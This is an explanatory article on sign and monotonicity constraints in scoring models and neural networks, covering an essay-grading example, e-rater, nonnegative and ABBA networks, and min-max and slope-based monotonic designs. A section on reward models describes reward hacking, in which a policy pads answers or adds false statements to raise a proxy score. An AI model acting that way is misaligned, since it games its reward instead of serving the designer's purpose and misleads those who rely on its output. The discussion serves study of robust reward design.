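# Sign and Monotonicity Constraints for Predictable and Auditable AI Behavior

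## What it means to fix the direction of an effect

A monotonicity constraint fixes in advance the direction in which an input to a mathematical model may move the output. A bank can require that its mortgage model never lowers an applicant's score because of a higher income, and an insurer can require that a past accident never lowers a premium. The Alan Turing Institute's *Monotonicity Constraints* lists both as typical uses. The simplest tool is a sign constraint, a rule that some number inside the model, such as the weight on an input, may not be negative (or may not be positive). Statisticians have fitted models under such rules for decades, and researchers now also build them into neural networks, hoping to make the networks easier to predict and check and harder to game.

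Constraining only the direction of an effect is appealing partly because people often know the direction without knowing the size. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how evaluators combine marks on separate criteria into an overall verdict, and they assumed little more than direction. For example, a more novel paper should be no less likely to get into a conference, other things equal. It is harder to know how much more likely it should be, and assuming, say, a straight-line relation settles that without evidence.

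### A program that scores written answers

Suppose a teacher wants a program to score short written answers. The program counts the correct claims and the errors in each answer and measures its length in hundreds of words. The teacher marks five answers by hand and fits a weighted sum of these three numbers to the marks.

| Answer | Correct claims | Errors | Length (hundreds of words) | Teacher's mark |
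|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary least squares, the standard method, picks the weights that make the sum of squared misses as small as possible. Here it reproduces all five marks exactly:

score = 1.5 + 1 × claims + 1.5 × errors − 0.5 × length

The fit now adds 1.5 marks for each error, more than it adds for a correct claim. B and C differ by one claim and one mark, so a claim is worth 1 mark. B and E differ only by a hundred words and half a mark, so a hundred extra words lower the grade by 0.5. Going from A to B adds a claim, an error and a hundred words and gains two marks, which leaves 1.5 for the error. The teacher never rewarded errors, but students who attempted more also made more of them, so the fit credited errors with marks that those students earned by attempting more.

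Real scoring programs have the same trouble. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a program that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, uses on exam essays. They note that raw error counts rise with essay length. They also note that the same feature can raise the score in one fit and lower it in another, because the features correlate strongly with one another and only weakly with the human marks. Loukina, Zechner and colleagues (2015), in *Feature selection for automated speech scoring*, computed 75 features of spoken English and oriented each so that a higher value should mean a better speaker. An unconstrained fit to about 10,000 responses gave positive weights to only 55% of the features.

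Now let the teacher impose two sign constraints: the weight on claims may not be negative, and the weight on errors may not be positive. Length stays free. The best fit that obeys them is, in rounded figures,

score = −0.52 + 1.65 × claims + 0 × errors + 0.15 × length

and it misses the teacher's marks by up to 0.46 of a point. The weight on errors has moved to the nearest value the rule allows, which is zero. So the constraint removed the absurd reward for mistakes without putting a penalty in its place, and a student can now make as many errors as they like for free. A rule of the form "never raises the score" always leaves room for "has no effect on the score".

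ETS has worked much this way. *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005) reports that e-rater's builders usually derived the weights from data but could set a counterintuitive weight to zero, and that they fixed the weight on length by judgment to keep it from counting too much. When Loukina and colleagues forced all weights in their speech model to be nonnegative, about half of the 75 features dropped out, and the model's correlation with human scores fell from 0.667 to about 0.65. Madnani and Loukina's *RSMTool* describes an open-source toolkit for building scoring models that includes nonnegative fits as a standard option.

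### Which answers the constraint can compare

To define a constraint for several inputs changing at once, we need an order on whole lists of inputs. We first flip the sign of the error count, so that a higher number is better for errors as it is for claims. One list is then at least another if each of its entries is at least the matching entry of the other. A function f is monotonic if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever the list y is at least the list x, which means that raising some inputs without lowering any others never lowers the output. Partial monotonicity requires this only for some chosen inputs and leaves the others free, so it compares two lists only when their free entries are equal.

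The teacher's constraint is partial because it doesn't fix the direction of length's effect. That seems right, since very short and very long answers may both be poor, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that a monotonic model loses accuracy on such inverted-U relations.

Many pairs of lists have no order. Answers D and E are both 300 words long, but D has four correct claims and two errors, while E has three correct claims and one error. Because D has more correct claims but also more errors, the two lists are incomparable. A scorer that computes claims minus half the errors gives D 3 and E 2.5. One that computes claims minus twice the errors gives D 0 and E 1. Both scorers are monotonic, so knowing only that a program obeys the constraint is not enough to tell which answer it will score higher.

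This is the usual situation. The five answers form ten pairs, and the teacher's constraint settles only one, B against C. More inputs leave a larger share of pairs unsettled. If ten inputs varied independently and without ties, two random lists would be comparable about once in 512 draws. Real features correlate, which makes more pairs comparable, but a long list of inputs still leaves most comparisons open. Even when the constraint settles the direction, it doesn't set the amount, so a claim may be worth a thousandth of a point or a thousand points.

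Monotonicity is one kind of shape constraint, which is any rule on the form of a learned function. Designers who want to specify more than the direction of an effect use others. The teacher could also require that the tenth correct claim add no more to the score than the second did (a concave effect), or that the score react more strongly to an error than to a correct claim.

### Hard and soft constraints

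In a weighted sum, the sign of an input's weight gives the direction of its effect, but this isn't always true in a neural network. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which training adjusts, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation. A common activation is the ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Because each layer feeds the next, the effect of an input depends on products of weights along many paths. Two negative weights in a row can produce a rising effect, so a network with negative weights may still be monotonic. If no weight is negative and no activation ever falls as its input rises, the whole network is guaranteed to be monotonic.

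*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) sorts the methods for constraining neural networks into two families. A hard constraint holds for every possible input, typically because the network's design makes it impossible to break. A soft constraint only encourages the right direction during training, usually through a penalty whenever the output moves the wrong way at a training example. Soft constraints take little compute and leave the network flexible, but they guarantee nothing away from the training examples. A network trained with such a penalty to score answers of 100 to 300 words could still give a 2,000-word answer a higher score for containing errors.

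A soft constraint can become a hard one if someone proves, after training, that the network obeys it everywhere. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a procedure that first trains the network with a penalty for violating the constraint. An algorithm then either certifies that the network is partially monotonic or returns points where it is not, and further training adds a penalty at those points.

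### When the score becomes a target

Suppose an AI company now uses the scoring program, which so far has only graded answers, to train a language model that writes them. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and training shifts it toward actions that receive higher rewards. The rule the system uses to choose its actions is its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network. The scoring program is now a reward model, which is a model trained on human or machine judgments to score outputs, and whose scores are used to train a policy.

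The teacher's program is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the teacher wants. A policy is reward hacking when it raises the measured reward in ways that do not serve the teacher's purpose. Under the constrained formula above, such a policy could pad every answer. It could also fill answers with false statements alongside the true ones, since the formula does not penalize errors.

How much the constraint helps here depends on the feature map, the computation that turns raw text into numbers for claims, errors and length. The constraint governs only the step from those numbers to the score. Attali and Burstein use the older terms "trins" for an essay's intrinsic qualities and "proxes" for the approximations of them that a machine can count.

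As e-rater's error feature shows, a feature can have the correct sign while the score still moves the wrong way when the text changes. To avoid penalizing long essays for their length, e-rater adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words, and takes a logarithm. Before the logarithm, a 200-word essay with one error has a rate of 2/200, or 1%. If the student adds 150 words containing a second error, the rate falls to 3/350, or about 0.86%. A scorer that is monotonic in the rate may then raise the score, even though the number of errors has doubled. At a fixed length, a second error would raise the rate, but writers don't keep length fixed when they revise.

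### Predictable, auditable, hard to exploit

Advocates of monotonic models tend to promise several benefits together. For example, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, write of "predictable, auditable, and robust representations". They constrain only one type of layer in a small language model and measure how well the model withstands word substitutions that an attacker picks to damage its output. The results are evidence about robustness to one kind of attack, but they do not show that an outsider can audit the model, and the paper offers no formal certificate for the model as a whole.

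The claims that a model is predictable, auditable, and hard to exploit need separate tests. A model is predictable here if someone can tell which direction its output will change before running it. It is auditable if an outsider can feasibly check a stated property of it. It is hard to exploit if an optimizer, such as a student or a training algorithm, cannot raise the score without doing what the designer wanted.

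A predictable model need not be auditable, because a network can be monotonic without outsiders being able to confirm it. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete, a result he traces to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025). Once someone has found a violation, two inputs and their outputs are enough to confirm it, but no known method can quickly show for every network that no violation exists. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network with three hidden layers of 20 units each, where a direct check already involves more than 800 binary variables. These results concern arbitrary networks. If the builder used only nonnegative weights and non-decreasing activations, an auditor can confirm monotonicity by reading through the weights. The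 effort an audit takes therefore depends on how the model came to be monotonic.

An auditable model, in turn, may be easy to exploit. The teacher's constrained formula is easy to audit because it has only three weights and a constant. Anyone who reads it can see that a thousand words of padding add 1.5 points, almost as much as a correct claim, so a student could learn from it to pad an essay. The formula would still pass the audit, since it obeys both of the teacher's constraints. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) had students and teachers write essays designed to trick the program into giving undeserved scores. ETS responded outside the scoring formula, by having later versions of e-rater flag such essays, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in *Stumping e-rater*.

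## Nonnegative weights and what they guarantee

The proof that nonnegative weights and non-decreasing activations make a network monotonic goes layer by layer. For a list of inputs x, the first layer computes h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), where W₁ holds the weights, b₁ holds the constants, and σ is the activation, which acts on each unit's total separately. The second layer computes h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on up to the output.

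If every entry of a list y is at least the matching entry of x, then f(x) ≤ f(y). Each unit in the first layer adds up terms of the form weight × input, plus a constant. No weight is negative, so moving from x to y cannot lower any term. The constant, whatever its sign, is the same for both lists, so the total cannot fall. The activation never falls as the total rises, so every unit's output for y is at least its output for x. The same argument then applies to each later layer, including the one that outputs f. Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, gives this proof for networks with a single input, which he uses to model how soft tissue such as a heart valve resists stretching.

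Nonnegative weights guarantee monotonicity only if the activation function never decreases. The ReLU meets this condition, but the GELU, a smooth alternative common in language models, decreases slightly over part of the range of negative inputs. A network with GELUs can therefore lower its output when an input rises, even if all its weights are positive.

The proof also covers partial monotonicity. The teacher from the earlier example wanted to leave the effect of length free. To allow this in a network, we let the first-layer weights on length take either sign and keep all the other weights nonnegative. When we compare two answers of equal length, the length term is the same for both, so it acts like another constant.

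Nonnegative weights alone don't limit how far the output moves, but making the constants nonnegative too gives a partial limit. *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks*, by Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor, shows that networks with nonnegative inputs, outputs, weights and constants are monotonic and "weakly scalable", which means that doubling every input at most doubles the output. If such a network uses ReLUs, no total is ever negative, so the ReLUs never cut anything off and the whole network reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant. The property is more useful with activations that flatten out.

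### Keeping the weights nonnegative during training

Training repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error, and these updates can make a weight negative. The crudest remedy is clipping. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) describes resetting negative weights to zero, or to small random numbers near zero, after every update. Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, uses a more general method called projection, which replaces the weights after each update with the nearest ones that satisfy all the constraints. If the only constraint is that weights be nonnegative, projection is the same as clipping to zero, because zero is the nearest permitted value to any negative number.

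Another approach is to train an unconstrained number v and compute the weight from it. Bahmani uses v², which is never negative. A small change in v changes v² by about 2v times as much, so a weight near zero barely responds to further training. The softplus function, ln(1 + eᵛ), is always positive, with a value of 0.69 at v = 0 and 0.0067 at v = −5. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses softplus to keep a parameter of a probability distribution positive, and it works the same way on weights. An auditor may prefer clipping because it can remove an input completely, whereas softplus leaves many tiny weights to review.

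All of these methods produce a hard constraint, but builders sometimes loosen it. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* warns that strict limits on the weights can trap training in poor solutions. It therefore softens the constraint with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values by learned factors, and accepts minor violations. Anyone checking such a network has to examine the rescaling factors as well as the weights, since a negative factor reverses the direction of a unit's effect.

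### Do nonnegative weights give readable parts?

A second argument for nonnegativity has little to do with direction. It holds that a model that can only add, never subtract, will learn parts that people recognize. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) is the classic source. Its method starts from a table V with one column per example, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and looks for two smaller tables, W and H, whose product WH is close to V. Each column of W is a part, and H records how much of each part each example uses. No entry in W or H may be negative.

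When parts and weights must be nonnegative, whatever a part adds stays in the picture, so the part has to fit inside every example that uses it. Without that constraint, a part could contain a smudge that belongs to no face, as long as another part subtracted it. Lee and Seung applied nonnegative matrix factorization to a database of faces and to articles from the Grolier encyclopedia, and reported that the learned parts were pieces of faces and groups of related words. Their evidence that the parts were readable was the learned images and word lists, which readers could judge by eye. They did not measure whether the parts helped anyone understand or predict anything.

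The parts also may not be mathematically unique. Suppose one short text contains "court" twice and "law" once, and another contains "court" once and "law" twice. An exact factorization can treat each word as a part, or it can treat each text as a part, with each text using one unit of its own part. Both versions use only nonnegative numbers, so nonnegativity alone doesn't determine the parts.

A nonnegative factorization may not be unique when its parts overlap. If every entry that part A uses also appears in part B, we can subtract a little of A from B without making anything negative, then use more of A wherever B occurs. This changes the parts but leaves the product the same. So in a unique factorization, for any two parts, each must contain an entry that the other lacks. By the same argument with W and H exchanged, each must also occur in some example where the other is absent. If every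 portrait used the same mouth and nose, for instance, the factorization could not be unique. The portraits would need several alternative mouths and noses, each missing from some of the faces.

Those requirements are necessary for uniqueness but don't guarantee it. For a fixed number of parts, the factorization is unique up to order and scale under two stronger conditions: each part has an entry that no other part has, and each part occurs alone in at least one example. In the case above, adding a text that contains only "court" and one that contains only "law" makes the factorization unique. Because parts can't be subtracted, a text that contains only "court" can come only from parts that contain only "court". Few real datasets include an example of every part alone, so a readable factorization may be one of many that fit equally well.

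Chorowski and Zurada applied the idea to neural networks in 2015. Neacșu describes their aim as networks whose hidden units (the units between input and output) correspond to identifiable concepts. Nonnegative weights make a hidden unit simpler in one respect, because each input can only raise its activation. Whether the unit then matches a concept depends on how people interpret it. Neacșu's experiments with nonnegative networks measure accuracy and robustness, but not whether units match concepts. Duan and colleagues still cite Lee and Seung when they argue that nonnegative reward factors are easier to interpret.

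### What a unit with fixed signs can store

Fixing the signs of a model's weights in advance limits what the model can do, and the extent of this limitation is clearest for the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. Neuroscientists care about this limitation because most synapses either excite or inhibit and don't switch between the two.

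Prescribing the signs of a perceptron's weights halves the number of random patterns it can store, as Legenstein and Maass (2008) recount in *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons*. Gardner showed in 1987 that, for large N, a perceptron with N inputs has weights that correctly classify up to about 2N random patterns of +1s and −1s with random labels. Amit, Campbell and Wong showed in 1989 that with prescribed signs the limit is exactly half that, or N. The same three authors proved in a companion paper that a perceptron with prescribed signs can learn any labeling it can represent.

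A loss of half is mild, given that the constraint allows only one of the 2ᴺ possible combinations of signs. But that result assumes random labels, and the loss is different when the inputs have an order. Legenstein and Maass consider a chain of inputs in which each is at least as large as the previous one in every entry. If a perceptron with nonnegative weights accepts one input, it must accept all the later ones, so the possible labelings differ only in where acceptance starts. For ten inputs in a chain, that leaves 11 of the 1,024 labelings. Without the constraint, a perceptron can produce all 1,024 if the ten inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). A teacher grading answers would want to exclude the other 1,013, because each fails an answer that is at least as good as one it passes.

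Prescribing the signs of a perceptron's weights barely reduces its maximum flexibility, as measured by the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that a model can label in every possible way. Legenstein and Maass prove that it is N + 1 for an ordinary perceptron and N for one with prescribed signs. They conclude that the constraint can't guarantee far fewer errors on new data in general. But when they drew sets of N random inputs with entries between 0 and 1, the share that a nonnegative perceptron could label in every way fell exponentially as N grew.

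Requiring nonnegative weights does not limit the classifications a perceptron can make if the entries of every input list add up to the same total T. Adding a large enough constant c to all the weights of any perceptron makes them nonnegative and raises every weighted sum by exactly cT. If the threshold also rises by cT, the perceptron classifies every input as before. Legenstein and Maass also tested totals that were only roughly equal. With 100 inputs, the share of sets that allowed every labeling dropped quickly as the totals spread out.

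Sign constraints also push many weights to exactly zero, as happened to the teacher's weight on errors. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (2022) predicts that an unconstrained perceptron's weights follow a bell curve at full capacity. Under a sign constraint, they form a spike at zero plus half a bell curve. Legenstein and Maass cite earlier work by Brunel and colleagues in which more than half of the weights were zero.

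*High performance associative memory models and sign constraints* tested networks that store patterns and recover them from damaged copies. With sign-constrained weights, capacity was roughly half the theoretical maximum and training took much longer. The constraint also made these networks less robust, since they recovered each pattern from a smaller range of damaged copies.

### Inputs that arrive with their negations

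The main loophole in sign constraints follows from the equal-totals argument. Suppose each yes-or-no input a, coded as 1 or 0, comes with its negation, 1 − a. This is a complemented input. Each pair adds up to 1, so N pairs always add up to N, and a perceptron with nonnegative weights can do everything an unconstrained one can.

The same trick works in networks with more than one layer. Exclusive-or is the function that returns 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. It is plainly not monotonic, since raising a from 0 to 1 while b is 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Yet this network computes it:

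output = relu(a + not-b − 1) + relu(not-a + b − 1)

Every weight is 1. The only negative numbers are the constants, which the proof of monotonicity allows.

| a | b | not-a | not-b | relu(a + not-b − 1) | relu(not-a + b − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | relu(0) = 0 | relu(0) = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | relu(−1) = 0 | relu(1) = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | relu(1) = 1 | relu(−1) = 0 | 1 |
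| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | relu(0) = 0 | relu(0) = 0 | 0 |

The proof still holds, and the network is monotonic in its four inputs (a, b, not-a and not-b). Raising a while holding not-a fixed would never lower the output, but this is impossible because not-a falls whenever a rises. Any two different lists of these inputs are incomparable, since each is higher than the other in some entry. The constraint therefore excludes no function of a and b, because every such function counts as monotonic in the four inputs.

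A nonnegative network can reproduce any table of N yes-or-no inputs, not just exclusive-or. It uses one unit for each row where the output should be 1. Each unit adds the N entries that match its row, using a or not-a as needed, and subtracts N − 1. After the ReLU, the unit returns 1 on its own row and 0 on all others. For inputs that vary continuously, a nonnegative network made only of ReLUs can produce only curves that bend upward. This limits the shape of an input's effect but not its direction.

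In *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements*, van Waarde, Scellier and Nguyen (2026) study trainable circuits of components such as resistors and diodes, where raising the input voltages can never lower an output voltage. They note that earlier designers deliberately got around this limit by duplicating the inputs and inverting the voltages in one copy, an arrangement called "dual-rail".

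A program with only positive weights can still, by accident, give a lower score when one of its inputs rises. Suppose a scoring program receives the share of an answer's sentences that make a claim, s, and the share that make none, 1 − s, and training gives these inputs weights of 1 and 3. Both weights are positive, so the program passes a sign check. But the score is s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, which falls as the share of sentences that make a claim rises. The same risk arises whenever the inputs are shares of a whole, such as the percentages of a text that deal with different topics. A check of the weights therefore also has to establish which inputs can change independently.

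### Almost nonnegative networks

ABBA networks apply a related trick inside the network. Neacșu developed them with Pesquet and others, and Pesquet, in *ABBA Neural Networks*, calls them "(almost) non-negative". All their layers have nonnegative weights except the first and the last. The name describes the layout of the weights in each layer between those two, where a block A and a block B each appear twice:

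[ A B ]
[ B A ]

This arrangement can replace negative weights if the first layer supplies each value h together with −h. An ordinary weight table W can be written as A − B, where A is its positive part and B is the size of its negative part. The top row then computes Ah − Bh, which is Wh, and the bottom row computes −Wh. For instance, a single weight of −3 gives A = 0 and B = 3, so the pair (h, −h) becomes (−3h, 3h). If the activation's output changes sign whenever its input does, as with the hyperbolic tangent, the next layer again receives a value and its negation. The last layer, whose weights can have either sign, combines the two copies. Neacșu reports that any network with signed weights has an ABBA form, and that ABBA networks can approximate the same wide range of functions as ordinary ones.

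She compared the designs on four image-classification tasks. The figures below are percent accuracies for the convolutional versions, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image.

| Task | Ordinary signs | All nonnegative | ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.68 | 93.27 | 98.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.20 | 83.09 | 90.17 |
| Rock-paper-scissors (hand shapes) | 98.86 | 67.30 | 99.08 |
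| CelebA (celebrity photos, two classes) | 90.17 | 61.04 | 90.21 |

The results in the middle column are poor mostly because the constraint doesn't suit the task. Nobody has reason to think a brighter pixel should always count toward "scissors". ABBA networks recover the accuracy by giving up monotonicity in the pixels.

They keep a manageable bound on sensitivity. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant limits the damage an attacker can do by slightly altering the input. Neacșu notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for shallow networks. With nonnegative weights, the effects along different paths never cancel, so if no activation amplifies its input, the worst case occurs when every unit passes on changes in full. Multiplying the weight tables together then gives the bound. For the ABBA layers, the calculation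 uses A + B in place of each table and multiplies the result by the separate bounds for the first and last layers.

Neuman, Dold and Petersen (2025), in *Stable learning using spiking neural networks equipped with affine encoders and decoders*, use a similar design for networks whose units communicate in pulses. All the weights between units are positive, while the encoder and decoder at the two ends are weighted sums plus constants. These networks can also approximate a wide range of functions. In ABBA networks, the doubled layers add parameters, which Neacșu names as one of the main obstacles to using deeper versions.

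## Networks that are monotonic by construction

A network with nonnegative weights and ReLU activations is always monotonic, but it cannot represent the many monotonic functions that are not convex. A function is convex if its slope never decreases as the inputs move along a straight line. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is also convex, and applying a ReLU to the sum keeps it convex. Every layer therefore computes convex functions of the network's inputs, including the final output.

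A ReLU network with nonnegative weights computes only convex functions, so it cannot closely approximate every monotonic function. For example, min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so it is monotonic but not convex. A convex function's value at x = 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. For min(x, 1), that average is 0.5, while the value at 1 is 1. A nonnegative ReLU network of any size therefore has an error of at least 0.25 at one or more of these three points. An ordinary ReLU network can compute min(x, 1) exactly as x − relu(x − 1), which needs one negative weight.

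For the teacher's scoring program, convexity means that each further correct claim must add at least as much as the one before, so the program could not stop giving credit after the fifth claim. Leaving an input unconstrained doesn't remove this limit. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) note in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that a ReLU network stays convex in all its inputs even if the first-layer weights may take either sign. If length were unconstrained, such a network could score medium-length answers lowest, but not highest.

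Nonnegative ReLU networks can't represent every function that is both monotonic and convex. Bakaev and colleagues prove that they can't even approximate max(x₁, x₂). In such a network, raising an input can switch ReLUs on but never off, so the effect of one input never shrinks as another rises. But at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, a small increase in x₁ raises the maximum by the same amount, while at x₂ = 3 the same increase has no effect. The network's average error over the unit square stays above a fixed positive number, however many layers it has.

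Early monotonic networks avoided these limits with S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which bends upward and then downward. Archer and Wang built perhaps the first in 1993, according to *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015). Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that sigmoid networks with positive weights can approximate any continuous monotonic function on a bounded region, using at most as many hidden layers as inputs. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that four layers are enough with activations that jump from 0 to 1, although monotonic networks can need many more units than ordinary ones.

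Sartor and colleagues explain that S-shaped activations are hard to train because they are nearly flat at both ends. When a unit's total input is 10, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.00005, so the unit barely responds to training. The output is also bounded, so the network cannot continue a rising trend beyond its training data.

### Repairs that keep the sign constraints

In 1997, Joseph Sill proposed replacing the activations with maxima and minima. His min-max network computes many weighted sums of the inputs, all with positive weights, and sorts them into groups. It takes the largest sum in each group and outputs the smallest of these:

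f(x) = minₖ maxₕ (wₖₕ · x + bₖₕ)

Here k indexes the groups and h indexes the sums within a group. Raising an input never lowers any of the sums, so it never lowers a maximum or minimum of them. Two groups with one sum each are enough to represent min(x, 1), with x in one group and the constant 1 in the other. Sill kept weights positive by computing them as exponentials, as *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018) describes. An exponential is never exactly zero, so in practice the second group's sum would be something like 1 + 0.001x.

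Min-max networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function f whose slopes have an upper limit. For a point p, one group of the network contains the constant f(p) and, for each input i, the function f(p) + M(xᵢ − pᵢ), where M is at least the sum of f's steepest slopes in each input. The group's maximum equals f at p and is never below f elsewhere, because it rises at least as fast as f can. The minimum over groups built for many points therefore equals f at every chosen point and is never below it, and more points give a closer fit. The network is monotonic for every input, but it approximates f well only in the region that the chosen points cover.

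The original design trains poorly because a single weighted sum determines the output at any given input, and each training example adjusts only that sum. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, write that such networks are "very difficult to train and not used in practice". Igel's smooth version from 2024 made them easier to train. It replaces the maximum of a and b with ln(eᵃ + eᵇ), and the minimum with a matching formula. The smooth maximum of 1 and 3, for example, is about 3.13. It rises whenever either number does, so the network stays exactly monotonic, and each training example adjusts every sum at least slightly. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) uses another smoothing, with a setting that brings it as close to the original as desired.

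Smoothing makes it harder to calculate the input value at which the network reaches a given level L. In the original network, a unit with weight w and constant a reaches L when its input is (L − a)/w, so a short formula gives the exact value for the whole network. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses the smooth version, so it has to search for this value numerically. Max-Monotone Networks, from *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), are a relative of Sill's design with small monotonic networks after the maxima.

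Runje and Shankaranarayana kept the ordinary layers and changed the activations. They start with the ReLU, which bends upward, and construct two more functions from it:

- −relu(−x), which equals min(x, 0) and bends downward
- x cut off at −1 and 1, which is flat at both ends

Each layer applies each of the three activation functions to some of its units. All three are nondecreasing, so the layer-by-layer proof for nonnegative weights still holds. The second activation, min(x, 0), can represent min(x, 1) as min(x − 1, 0) + 1, with both weights equal to 1. Runje and Shankaranarayana illustrate the difference by fitting x³ between −1 and 1, which is concave for negative x. With the ReLU alone, going from 2 to 32 units did not significantly improve the fit.

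Their first layer also allows nonpositive weights for inputs that should lower the output, and unrestricted weights for free inputs. This makes the network partially monotonic for all input values. Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that it can approximate any continuous monotonic function on a closed, bounded region. Their proof uses only the third activation, which can approximate a step function.

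Sartor and colleagues proved in 2025 that the third activation is unnecessary. The ReLU levels off on the left and its reflection, min(x, 0), levels off on the right. If the activations of successive layers level off on alternating sides, a network with nonnegative weights and three hidden layers can match any monotonic function at any finite set of points, as closely as desired. The two activations together can make a jump. For a positive number a,

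relu(min(ax, 0) + 1)

is 0 up to x = −1/a and 1 from x = 0 onward, so a large a makes the rise almost vertical.

The rest of the proof constructs a step function. The first layer draws boundaries that separate pairs of points with different target values. The next two layers combine these boundaries into one region for each point, containing exactly the points whose target value is at least as high. The last layer adds the height of each step, which is never negative because the target is monotonic.

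The same theorem also applies to networks whose weights are all nonpositive, which are monotonic if they have an even number of layers because the sign reversals cancel in pairs. For example, two such layers with weights of −1 compute min(x, 1) as 1 − relu(1 − x). Two nonpositive layers with a ReLU between them are equivalent to two nonnegative layers with a reflected ReLU between them, so the network effectively alternates between the two activations, as the theorem requires, while using only ordinary ReLUs. Sartor and colleagues show that four layers of nonpositive weights with ordinary ReLUs can approximate every monotonic function, whereas nonnegative weights with the same ReLUs give only convex functions.

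Such networks can fail to start learning. If all the constants begin at zero, a positive input gives a negative total at every unit of the first layer, and every ReLU returns zero. The design that Sartor and colleagues finally recommend lets each weight take either sign:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. As x rises, σ(x) rises or stays level. σ(−x) falls or stays level, but multiplying it by a negative weight turns any fall into a rise. The layer is therefore monotonic whatever weights training produces. An auditor can't tell the direction of an effect from the signs of the weights, and has to check that the program applies the formula correctly. Sartor and colleagues left open whether activations that never level off, such as the leaky ReLU, can also be made to work.

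### Constraining the slope

A function of one input is increasing if its slope is always positive. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore let a network supply the slope and then integrate it:

F(x) = β + ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt

The network f can have any structure and weights of any sign, as long as its last activation keeps the output above zero. To approximate min(x, 1), f would be close to 1 up to x = 1 and close to 0 after that. Any increasing function with a continuous slope is the integral of that slope. An ordinary network can approximate the slope, so the design can approximate all such functions. Wehenkel and Louppe wanted it for models of probability distributions, where each step must be invertible.

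Other inputs may affect both f and β in any way, so the guarantee covers only one input, but it holds at every value of that input and for every fixed setting of the others. The guarantee applies to the exact integral, but a computer only estimates the integral from samples of f, and the estimate can fall as x rises if f changes quickly between samples. Suppose the program takes two samples, at 0 and x, and multiplies their average by x. If f(0) = 1, f(1) = 3 and f(1.1) = 1, the estimate drops from 2 to 1.1 as x goes from 1 to 1.1. Wehenkel and Louppe use a much more accurate rule, but it still needs more samples when f can change more sharply.

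Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, limit the slope of a network and then add a straight line steep enough to outweigh any fall. Suppose the slope of g always lies between −1 and 1. When x rises by 1, g can fall by at most 1, so g(x) + x cannot decrease. The slope of the sum lies between 0 and 2. Here is one function that obeys the limit:

| x | g(x) | g(x) + x |
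|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 1.7 |

Between x = 1 and x = 2, g falls by 0.8, but the sum still rises by 0.2. Between x = 2 and x = 3, g falls with slope −1, the steepest allowed, so the sum stays level. The sum equals min(x, 1) if g stays at 0 until x = 1 and then falls with slope −1.

With several inputs, the slope of g in each one must lie between −λ and λ, where λ is a number the designer picks. The network is then

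f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the inputs that should raise the output)

The designer leaves free inputs out of the sum. The monotonicity guarantee holds for all input values, including those far from the training data.

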